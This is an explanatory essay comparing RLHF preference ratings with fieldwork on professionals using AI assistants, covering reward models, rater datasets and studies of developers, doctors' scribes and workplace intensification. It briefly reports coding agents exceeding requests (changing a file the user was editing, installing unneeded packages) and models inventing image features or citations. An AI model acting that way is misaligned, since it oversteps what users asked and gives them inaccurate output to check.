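# What fieldwork on professionals using AI reveals that lab preference data misses

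## How assistants learn from ratings, and what counts as fieldwork

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text a fragment at a time, which their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. Part of that further training uses ratings. People compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the kind they preferred. The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Clinicians, lawyers, programmers and social workers now use these assistants in their jobs, and researchers have done fieldwork on this use by observing them, interviewing them and collecting records of their work. Developers can learn what a good assistant does from both ratings and fieldwork, but the two come from people in very different positions, and developers have a much more established way of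 using ratings in training.

### From two answers to a trained assistant

After its first round of training, on a vast body of text, a language model continues documents more readily than it answers questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, a model that had been through the later stages of training, replies in two sentences. Instruction tuning, in which developers show the model many questions with good answers, produces part of this change. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the resulting model.

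Training on ratings starts with preference pairs. To make one, the developer has the model write two answers to a prompt and asks a rater to pick one. Raters are people paid or asked to judge AI outputs, usually outside any job in which the output would be used. Some projects have raters use a scale instead. An early Anthropic project used eight steps, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but the trainers still reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers. Two wrong answers can make a usable pair if one is clearer, safer or less wrong. Developers often buy these choices in bulk. According to Lambert, they agree on detailed written instructions with a data vendor, which delivers the work in weekly batches, and a smaller contract costs around $500,000.

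Nobody could collect a human verdict on every answer that a model writes during training, so the developer builds a stand-in for the rater. This is the reward model. It is usually a copy of the language model with its final stage altered, so that for any prompt and answer it puts out a single number, the score. To fit the scores, trainers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

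P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The formula converts this gap of 1 into a probability of about 0.73 that a rater will choose A. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. A rater would therefore probably prefer a high-scoring answer to the alternatives, but that answer may still not be good enough to use.

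Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31, and a small adjustment widens the gap between the two scores. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and the adjustment is nearly three times as large and in the opposite direction. Over many pairs, the scores settle where they best predict what raters choose.

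In the last step, the assistant writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's internal parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers repeat this many times. They also keep the assistant fairly close to its starting point, because the score only approximates what people want, and optimizing too hard for it can raise the score without improving the answers. A later variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the same preference pairs.

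The assistant learns what a rater knows about the task only through the rater's choice between two texts. This limit is also what makes the method attractive, because raters never have to explain their choices. Lambert traces RLHF to problems whose goals people find hard to specify, and points out that telling a better answer from a worse one is far easier than writing a good one.

### What else shapes an assistant in 2026

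Ratings are now one of several tools developers use to shape assistants, and written principles are another. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of principles. A model then picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and its choice replaces a rater's. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which sets out how it intends its models to behave.

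A rubric is a narrower, written list of criteria that another model uses to score an output. Lambert reproduces one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its hard rules include naming exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, while its softer criteria include clear organisation and engaging language. When a task has a checkable result, developers can replace judgment with a program that runs tests on a piece of code, or compares a mathematical answer with the known one, and rewards the model accordingly. Users also give feedback by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two answers shown side by side. Some companies train on these clicks, and others only use them to compare versions of a model.

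Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each of these counts. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes principles, rubrics and automatic checks as the main ways developers now improve models. Lambert's account is more mixed. AI feedback has taken over much of what raters once did, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the exact balance in the latest models is unknown. Whatever the proportions, somebody has to put a principle, a rubric or a test into words or code before it can steer a model, whereas a rater can act on a standard that nobody has written down.

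### The forms of fieldwork

Fieldwork here means research that uses observation, interviews or records to study people doing their own work, which would go on without the researcher. Spangher and colleagues distinguish elicited judgments, which a researcher asks for, from found judgments, which people make anyway, as when an editor accepts a paper or a programmer merges a change. Preference pairs from paid raters are elicited. Fieldwork collects found judgments, although interviewers also elicit many.

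Suppose a social worker has just made a home visit. An AI scribe has recorded the conversation and drafted the official record from it, and the draft is now on her screen.

A researcher could sit beside her and watch. Observation shows what people do, including habits they would never think to mention. She might check the children's names first, or keep a paper notebook because she does not trust the recording. But observation is slow and covers few people, some of whom will behave differently with a stranger in the room.

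In contextual inquiry, the researcher also asks questions during the work, such as "Why did you delete that sentence?" The professional can then explain the choice while the work is still in front of them both.

Interviews usually take place away from the task. In thematic coding, researchers label passages of the transcripts with short codes ("worried about court", "draft too formal") and group the codes into themes. Often two people code separately and then settle their differences. Researchers learn from interviews what practitioners value and fear, and what happened weeks or months after the AI wrote something, but the accounts depend on memory and on what people are willing to admit about their own practice.

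The last form uses traces, the records that work leaves behind. The scribe's draft and the note the social worker finally signed form a draft-edit pair. A programmer leaves session logs, which show what he asked a coding agent (an AI system that reads and changes files and runs commands in a software project) to do, what it did, and where he stopped or corrected it. Traces provide large amounts of exact data on behaviour, but not the reasons for it. The social worker may have cut a sentence because it was false, because it was unkind, or because she was tidying the text.

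Fieldwork and ratings can overlap. A professional who clicks thumbs-down on an AI-drafted visit note is giving a rating, but she was on the visit and has to file the note. The preference pairs described in most RLHF research come from people who weren't present for the work and don't have to use the result.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Fieldworkers look partly for knowledge that practitioners use without stating it. *Tacit Knowing*, a 1962 paper by the philosopher Polanyi, begins from the observation that people who can ride a bicycle cannot say how they keep their balance. In his book *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of a familiar face, which we can pick out of a million without being able to say how.

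Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person relies on many details while attending to the whole they form, as a reader relies on letters while attending to what the text means. He argued that a detail loses its meaning when the person focuses on it, and that people may be unsure or even unaware of the details they rely on. This is a problem for anyone who plans to learn a profession's standards by asking about them.

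The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, thought that Polanyi's term covered three different things. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe in principle if someone put in the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, as the rules of ordinary speech do, and an individual picks it up by spending time among the members. Collins ranked the three as weak, medium and strong, by how hard each is to make explicit.

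His own early fieldwork shows how much professionals can pass on to each other without stating it. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser that laboratories in the United States already had working. Written instructions were available, but no scientist managed to build the laser from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had got something essential from personal contact. For example, the electrical lead at the top of the device had to be short, and some builders got it right by copying an existing laser without knowing that the length mattered.

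*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins's book, argues that if nobody knew the lead mattered in this case, it is odd to call the short lead a piece of knowledge, tacit or otherwise, because it was just a feature of a copying process. More broadly, it argues that Collins describes tasks when he means to describe what people know about them. This seems right as a point about the word "knowledge", but it matters little to someone who wants to teach a machine to do the job well. The short lead worked, and a builder who reproduced it by copying the example, without noticing the detail, could not have mentioned it in an interview.

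Collective tacit knowledge is the kind most relevant to professions. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) even defines a group by the tacit knowledge a person must acquire to join it. By this definition, gravitational-wave physicists are a group and people with brown hair are not. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, retell a small study of these physicists. Collins had sent several of them a paper in which a university physics professor attacked the orthodox design of the field's detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. One respondent praised the text, the equations and the figures, and said of the author, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The respondents still recognised it as fringe work and did not follow it up.

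When Collins asked why, they said that they had never heard of the journal or the author, that the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and that the time for arguing against relativity had passed. Other reasons were vaguer, such as something in the style. Even the reasons they could state are hard to turn into rules. Collins and Thorne remark that one could compute an index of self-citation, but it is hard to know where to set the limit. They add that journals of this sort can fool scientists from other specialties. A capable outsider asked to judge the paper on its merits would have had clear equations and good figures to judge by.

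The physicists' answers also show that people can sometimes put tacit knowledge into words. Most of the norms that matter in offices and clinics are tacit in a looser sense, in that practitioners apply them and recognise them when someone else points them out, but seldom state them unprompted. A good interviewer can draw out many of these norms, but attempts to capture everything through interviews have a discouraging record. In the 1980s and 1990s, AI researchers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into code. Collins attributes the failures of that approach to its attempt to describe a group's practice from outside. Models that learn from examples do not depend on how specialists describe their own work, which is one reason to take edits and logs seriously as training material.

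It is also a reason to take ratings seriously. A gravitational-wave physicist comparing two papers would convey the group's judgment through the preference pair without having to explain it. But that works only if the rater belongs to the group and can see what a member would see at work. A rater given the transcript of the social worker's home visit and two candidate notes can tell which note reads better, and probably which one sticks closer to the transcript. But he was not in the house, so he cannot tell that the mother was being sarcastic, and he may not know how a family court will read the phrase "mother claims". He also will not have to defend the note in that court, or visit the family again next week after they have read it. The comparison with fieldwork is therefore about what raters do not see, do not know or do not have to live with, which is a separate issue from how reliably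 they judge what they are shown.

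## What ratings record and what they leave out

What a developer can learn from a preference pair depends on who chose, what they saw on screen, and what instructions they followed. Developers publish little of this information. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods behind it. But a few projects have described their raters in detail, and other researchers have analyzed the public datasets.

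### Who rated what

The best-known early description is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier models in a web interface. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a test of how they handled harmful content and the preferences of different demographic groups. For each prompt, a contractor ranked 4 to 9 answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs to compare. The contractors worked from detailed written instructions, could question the researchers in a shared chat room, and agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

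OpenAI's contractors had to infer what each customer wanted, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. OpenAI acknowledged that they might infer wrongly. At first the contractors also marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they had no way of knowing how people would use the text, and OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much speculation. The contractors marked narrower features instead, such as sexual content or language unsuitable for a customer assistant.

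A few people can supply much of a dataset. For *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions by browsing the web, 56 contractors produced the training data, and five of them contributed about half of it.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger effort at the chip maker NVIDIA, in which more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions produced a final dataset of 40,476 samples. The prompts came from two public collections of conversations with chatbots. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for languages other than English. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale that ran from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction, and wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. They could search the web but could not use AI tools. Code raters checked,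 among other things, whether the code had enough comments and followed established coding styles, but they could not check whether it followed the conventions of the project it would have gone into.

The guidelines excluded much professional work from the dataset. Raters had to flag and skip any task that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, contained real personal data such as names or phone numbers, or relied on a file whose text was missing from the conversation. These rules are sensible for a public dataset, but they would exclude a social worker's record of a home visit or a lawyer's question about a client's claim.

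Raters could also answer "Neither response is valid". If even one did, Wang and colleagues removed the sample. For each remaining sample, they kept the three ratings that agreed best, and discarded the sample if those three still differed widely. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high (0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect), partly because of this cleaning. The cleaning probably makes the reward model steadier, but it also leaves the dataset with no case in which a rater rejected both answers, as someone doing the job might well have done.

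### What raters reward

Raters seldom explain their choices at length, so researchers have to infer the reasons. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require guessing those reasons in advance. It converts each of the two answers being compared into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference using a few of 32 recurring features. A language model then uses examples of each feature to describe it in words, such as "uses emojis". A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when length is held constant.

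The team applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions that have objectively correct answers. Raters consistently preferred direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare models, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points, while giving advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised it by 7. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on such choices may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether. Professionals who have to act on an answer may especially need to know when the model is unsure.

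Most other preferences varied with the setting. Answers that refused a request lost 31 points on LMArena, often when the competing answer was unsafe, whereas raters in HH-RLHF preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. In the Community Alignment dataset, recommendations that stressed sustainability lost 34 points. Most of those raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the researchers concluded from reading the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on the same pairs could easily learn that people dislike sustainability.

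These features only correlate with choices, and they capture about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that a full reward model achieves, so they don't describe everything that influences raters. But the method does show that a dataset can record a preference only about something on which the two answers differ. If both answers sound certain, no choice between them can show that the rater wanted some doubt.

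### When there is no preference behind the rating

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research to ask whether raters hold the preferences their ratings appear to express. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave barely related answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

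Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about what the rater values, to genuine preferences, which carry the most. To locate a rating on it, they propose four checks of consistency:

- whether the rater gives the same item a similar score on another occasion;
- whether the score survives a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone;
- whether it survives a change in the order of presentation;
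- whether the rater takes compatible positions on related items.

The researchers tried the first check on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of those cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical, and they sorted these cases by the likely cause of the score gap.

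| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example, with the same rater's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the task demands an answer | A stock greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or a faulty form | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47, 1 | 4 |
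| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a moral judgment on people who lead insurrections: 63, 85 | 1 |

The last column covers only inconsistent ratings, so it does not show that 57% of all ratings are empty. The boundary between the first two categories also depends partly on definition, because the researchers judged from an item's content whether anyone could have had a preference about it.

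The wording check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors did not cancel out over many raters, as random errors would. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The labels a developer trains on can therefore depend heavily on which raters are kept. The filtered labels may not be better, since a rater who gives almost everything a score near 100 will look very consistent.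 Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

They accept that raters probably hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, which covers many ordinary comparisons. Their evidence also comes from scores for single items, many of them political or dangerous, and professional documents may be easier to judge consistently. But they describe one problem that no consistency check will find. Raters may interpret a word like "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and each may apply that interpretation consistently. For example, one rater might think a good clinical note is complete, while another thinks it is one a colleague can absorb in a minute, and both would pass all four checks.

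### What perfect rankings still leave out

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that training could still go badly wrong even if a developer solved all of these problems and had unlimited raters who never made a mistake. A ranking records which answer is better but not by how much. That matters because a model cannot work out the ideal behaviour for every prompt and has to rely on general habits.

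Their proof treats training as an election in which the prompts are the voters and the model's possible habits are the candidates. A small example with the same structure, but invented requests and numbers, shows the difficulty. An assistant receives two clear requests and one ambiguous one. It cannot tell them apart in advance, so it must handle all three the same way. The table shows how useful each habit is on each request, from 0 to 1.

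| Habit | Clear request | Clear request | Ambiguous request | Total usefulness | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer straight away | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Ask a question first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Answer, and state the assumption made | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Stating the assumption is the best habit overall, because it adds only a little clutter to responses to the clear requests and keeps the response to the ambiguous one from going wrong. Yet even a flawless rater would rank it second every time. The last column scores the habits by the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Earlier research had shown that standard RLHF amounts to this rule. Under it, answering straight away beats stating the assumption by 4 points to 3.

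A better algorithm would not solve this. Suppose stating the assumption were worth only 0.1 on each request. The rankings would be the same, but the total for stating the assumption would fall to 0.3, and answering straight away really would be best. A method that receives only rankings cannot distinguish this case from the original one, so whichever habit it chooses will be wrong in one of them.

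Zhao and colleagues generalise the point. For any pretrained model and any method of learning from rankings alone, the trained model falls short of the best achievable one on some goal, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of habits available. A hundred times as many habits raises this minimum shortfall tenfold. The theorem assumes that possible prompts far outnumber both the habits and the distinctions the model can draw between prompts, which is realistic. This worst-case result shows that such goals exist, but not how often developers encounter them.

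Disagreement among real raters might solve this problem. If they split almost evenly on the clear requests and nearly all favour the stated assumption on the ambiguous one, the splits show how large the differences in usefulness are, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns them into scores. Zhao and colleagues argue that this works only if disagreement varies with usefulness in a known way, which developers can rarely verify. They also prove that the problem remains under another natural pattern of disagreement.

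They offer some evidence that the problem arises in practice. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one direct and one with backtracking, where the model stops to reconsider its earlier steps. A language model standing in for a human rater preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This is weaker evidence than a human rater's judgments, but the result is easy to believe, because backtracking looks like wasted words when the model got the question right anyway. Raters would plausibly undervalue many professional habits for the same reason. Reading back a drug dose or looking up every citation is a small nuisance on most days and prevents a serious error on a few, so it would tend to lose when raters compare answers one case at a time.

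In theory, a modest number of ratings on an absolute scale removes most of the difficulty. For example, raters could flag especially poor answers or say how strongly they prefer one. Wang and colleagues' scale roughly records how strong a preference is. Raters could also flag poor answers by choosing "neither", but the researchers discarded the samples in which anyone did.

### An invented case: the fuller note

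Imagine an AI scribe has recorded a clinic visit and written two drafts of the note. The fuller draft lists every symptom the patient said she did or did not have. The shorter draft covers the reason for her visit, a change in her medication and the plan. The developer shows the transcript and both drafts to 100 raters, and 70 prefer the fuller one. The score gap between the drafts that best fits this vote is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. Training on many such votes makes the scribe write fuller notes, but the clinicians who have to sign them delete half of each one.

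The raters can check a draft against the transcript, and on that test they correctly prefer the fuller draft because it leaves less out. Adding raters would reduce the standard error of the 70% figure from about 4.6 percentage points with 100 votes to about 0.5 with 10,000, but the figure would still measure what raters prefer rather than what clinicians will sign. The score also does not show who was in the minority. The 30 votes for the shorter draft could have come from people who were not paying attention, or from the only people in the group who had ever signed a clinical note, and the fitted gap would be 0.85 either way.

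Comparing two drafts leaves out much of what bears on the clinician's decision. She has to check every sentence before she signs, after each of perhaps twenty visits a day, whereas a rater reads the draft once. She is also liable for the note, so a sentence that the scribe misheard becomes her own statement. Some consequences come weeks later, when a colleague covering the next appointment misses the medication change among the symptoms, or the patient reads the note at home. Her clinic may keep the medication list elsewhere in the record, so repeating it in the note creates two lists that can differ. She can also discard both drafts and write three lines herself, while a rater has to pick one.

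The developer could add a "neither" button and tell raters to favour notes that are quick to check, but the second remedy requires knowing that checking time is the problem. In discussing backtracking, Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that telling raters to reward a good habit works if the developer already knows which habit to reward. Records of clinicians' edits could show whether they really cut AI drafts in this way.

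### The case for ratings, and for expert raters

Ratings have advantages over fieldwork, most obviously cost. For *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, a Microsoft study, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) collected 3,853 judgments from 411 finance professionals in 21 days, paying each participant $15, or roughly $6,000 in all. Ratings are also controlled. Several people judge the same two answers to one prompt, and the developer can repeat or reword an item to test the raters, as the checks of Ghafouri and colleagues require. In fieldwork, a clinician signs a note once, and nobody finds out what she would have done with a different draft. Raters can also judge an untested model's output without exposing any patient to it.

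Ratings have also worked. Lambert credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues think their impossibility result matters less for teaching a model to follow instructions, because habits of cautious compromise are less important there than in difficult reasoning. Wang and colleagues' carefully collected data produced reward models that beat the best earlier ones by about 10 percentage points on two standard tests. Developers can also repair faults once they know about them. When Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena choices in which voters had favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, a reward model's accuracy on the safety part of a benchmark rose from 9% to 46%, with no loss elsewhere.

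The remaining objection is that crowd raters do not know the profession, and the natural remedy is to recruit people who do. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who entered their own medical questions and compared answers from two unnamed models. They could vote for either answer, a tie or neither. Their comments show their expertise. One clinician recognised a structure in brain tissue as typical of Alzheimer's disease and pointed out that one of the models had invented a feature of the image, an error few crowd raters would catch. Another reported that a model had cited a reference that did not exist. The clinicians took a median of 55 seconds to vote, while typical LMArena visitors, according to Wu and colleagues, spend only a few seconds.

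Bold type made an answer more likely to win among clinicians too, although lists made it slightly less likely. Only 153 of the votes came with a reason. The most common reason, at about a third, was depth and detail, while accuracy accounted for about a fifth. For questions about documentation, such as requests for note templates or a letter appealing against an insurer's decision, depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons. The numbers are small, but they suggest that clinicians may prefer fuller documents, much as the 70% in the invented case did. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive wrong answer could also win votes.

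Experts sometimes disagree with one another too. In the pilot of the Microsoft study, 107 finance professionals compared three AI-written answers to each of 101 questions about companies. One answer won more than 60% of the votes on only 25 of the questions. Ling and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to legitimate differences in professional approach. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 judgments of conversations, answering the same questions as crowd raters. The study compares crowds and language models against the level of agreement among the experts, rather than treating the experts' labels as the truth, because the experts sometimes differed for good reasons.

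Ling and colleagues also asked participants what they liked and what they would change, which made it possible to test how much can be learned from a vote alone. A language model produced one set of revised answers from the written critiques and another from the votes alone, which required it to infer why an answer had won. Another 100 professionals, who did not know which version was which, rated both kinds of revision above the original winners. Revisions based on critiques made more improvements specific to finance, while those based on votes were better at removing irrelevant material. Votes alone evidently provide useful information, and short written comments add information of a different kind.

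Even so, the finance professionals were judging briefs that they did not have to present to anyone. The clinicians on MedArena asked their own questions, but the site told them not to enter identifiable patient information, so they could not test the models on a patient's full record. Expert raters know the field, but their ratings are about as detached from any particular patient or client as the crowd's were.

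## Watching professionals at work

Researchers have watched programmers, doctors and the staff of a technology company at work. Watching people work, a researcher can see what happens between one AI answer and the next, such as a programmer undoing a change or a doctor repeating something aloud so that a microphone picks it up.

### How programmers keep control of an agent

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of professional experience use coding agents on their own tasks. Each developer worked for 45 minutes over a video call, thinking aloud, and then gave a 30-minute interview. Five were working on production software, and the rest on research prototypes, open-source projects or personal projects. The team also surveyed 99 experienced developers found through public software projects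 related to AI.

None of the 13 developers did the "vibe coding" that the title refers to, in which a person tells an agent what to build and pays little attention to the code. Eleven had something to design, and all of them kept control of the plan. Eight wrote it themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one had the agent polish a plan that a human had written. Two of the plans had 70 steps or more, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Across the group, the median was about two steps per prompt. One developer's prompt described a new feature in three steps and told the agent to do only the first.

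Developers controlled the code itself in different ways. Nine developers, all working in areas they knew well, reviewed every change the agent made. When something was wrong, five of them told the agent to fix it and four fixed it by hand, one of them to avoid "re-explaining everything later". Three others, all on unfamiliar tasks, stated what they wanted and let the agent lead, without necessarily reading its code. They still watched its decisions and tested what the program did. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and the third used a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it, to find out why the agent's code wasn't working correctly.

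This difference probably arises because an expert can tell from a changed line whether it belongs in the project, while a newcomer learns more from running the program. If so, the nine experts needed changes from the agent that were small enough to read, while the three newcomers needed to see what the agent was deciding and to have something they could test. Three people are too few to establish a rule, but the difference would not even show up in preference pairs, which do not normally record how well the person asking knew the code.

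The thirteenth developer wrote his code himself and used the agent to explain a project he did not know. When it changed a file he was editing, without being asked, he said, "Well, that's not nice." Programmers who share a project would expect each other not to do this, but few would think to write the rule down for a rater. The change may even have been a good one, and a rater comparing two finished versions of the file could not tell that the developer had been editing it at the time.

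Eight of the 13 also said that agents did more than they had asked for, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unneeded packages. This extra work can look like an advantage in a side-by-side comparison, as the fuller clinical note did, but it gives the developer more to check.

The survey by Huang and colleagues gives some idea of how widely developers share these views. In it, 33 respondents called agents suitable for small, simple tasks and 1 called them unsuitable. The count was 28 to 2 for following a well-defined plan, but 3 to 17 for working with existing or old code and 2 to 15 for business logic or anything requiring knowledge of the field. One respondent complained that the agent wrote new code for functions that the core libraries already had. Because the respondents were mostly enthusiasts, who rated their enjoyment of working with agents at 5.1 out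 of 6, their complaints are more informative than their praise.

### What an AI scribe misses in the consulting room

An AI scribe has less context than a coding agent, which can read the files. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who had used scribes. Two researchers shadowed five of the doctors for up to four hours each, observing visits from the patient's arrival until the doctor finished the documentation. The other 12 demonstrated their routine on a shared screen. The researchers then interviewed all 17, basing their questions on what they had seen. Most of the findings came from these interviews.

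Fourteen of the doctors described scribes leaving out things that nobody had said aloud. One had discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer. The cancer was the background to all three topics, but both of them knew about it and didn't need to mention it, so the note left it out. A rater checking the note against a transcript could not have noticed the omission.

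Patients also point to where it hurts. When someone said that it hurt "here", one of the shadowed doctors would answer, "Oh, right there on your medial left knee," so that the scribe could record the place. Doctors also found themselves announcing normal examination findings, which mean little to a patient but belong in a note. Some of this helped, because patients heard more about what the doctor was doing and why. But doctors have good reasons to keep some observations to themselves. One told a patient that she had a lump that needed further investigation, and only later recorded that the mass was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. "I would never say that to her," the doctor explained.

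Scribes also included details that should have been left out. One of the shadowed doctors saw a patient who mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe listed it as the primary diagnosis. Another saw a man whose wife mentioned her own sore leg during the appointment, and the scribe added it to his note.

A developer could solve part of this by giving the scribe access to the patient's record, which would contain the cancer diagnosis. But the record would not include what the doctor had just felt with her fingers and chosen not to say. She would need a convenient way to add that after the patient left. One doctor already did this by typing an instruction to add that the patient had significant health anxiety.

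Other effects of a scribe do not appear in the note. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) put trained observers in the room for 169 consultations at Singapore General Hospital. Nine clinicians each held one clinic session with the hospital's own scribe and one without it. The observers timed how long each clinician looked at the patient and how long they used the computer. Software logs would have been cheaper, but they record how long a note is open, whether or not anyone is working on it.

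| Average per consultation | Without the scribe | With the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Time using the computer | 5.3 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Share of the consultation spent looking at the patient | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Total time per patient, including documentation | 13.7 minutes | 13.2 minutes |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the third was not. Tan and colleagues conclude that the scribe let clinicians give more of their effort to the patient but did not get patients through the clinic faster. A hospital deciding whether a scribe would improve consultations or shorten queues could not have learned this by comparing clinical notes. The study was small, its clinicians were experienced users of the tool who chose which sessions to have observed, and the scribe was not randomly assigned.

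Typing their own notes had also helped some of the doctors in Toronto. Five of the 17 reported that they remembered patients less well when a scribe wrote the note. One used to notice while typing that the note was short, and realise that there were more questions to ask. With a scribe, a doctor may not notice the missing questions until after the patient has gone home.

### Costs that build up over months

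A visit of a few hours is too short to show how AI changes a job over time. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of UC Berkeley's business school, spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. They published early findings in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they were on site two days a week from April to December 2025. Ye sat in on meetings, watched how people moved between tasks, and asked them to walk her through their workflows. The study included about 40 interviews across engineering, product, design, research and operations. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (2026), the company did not force anyone to use AI.

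Ye told Laura Counts of the business school in an interview that work grew more intense in three ways. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They filled their breaks with work, sending prompts over lunch, before a meeting or in the evening because it took so little effort. They also kept several tasks going at once. In his blog post *9th February 2026*, Willison (2026) quotes examples from the researchers' article, including people who wrote code by hand while an AI produced an alternative version, and others who revived long-postponed tasks because an AI could handle them in the background.

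These changes reinforced one another. Once people had shown they could do more, expectations rose and the extra effort became normal. One worker had expected to save time and work less, but told the researchers, "You just work the same amount or even more."

Suppose a designer at such a company uses her lunch break to ask an assistant for a small piece of code, which she would previously have left to an engineer. That answer and the next 20 are correct and clear, and any rater would approve of them. She is worn out by how many answers she asks for, when she asks for them, and the fact that the code is now partly her job, none of which is a feature of any single answer. Her own ratings would not show the problem either. Ye found that people described momentum and a sense of expanded ability when they talked about individual moments of using AI, but felt busier and more stretched when they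 looked back over their work as a whole. Training an assistant on her reactions in the moment could make it even easier for her to start one more task.

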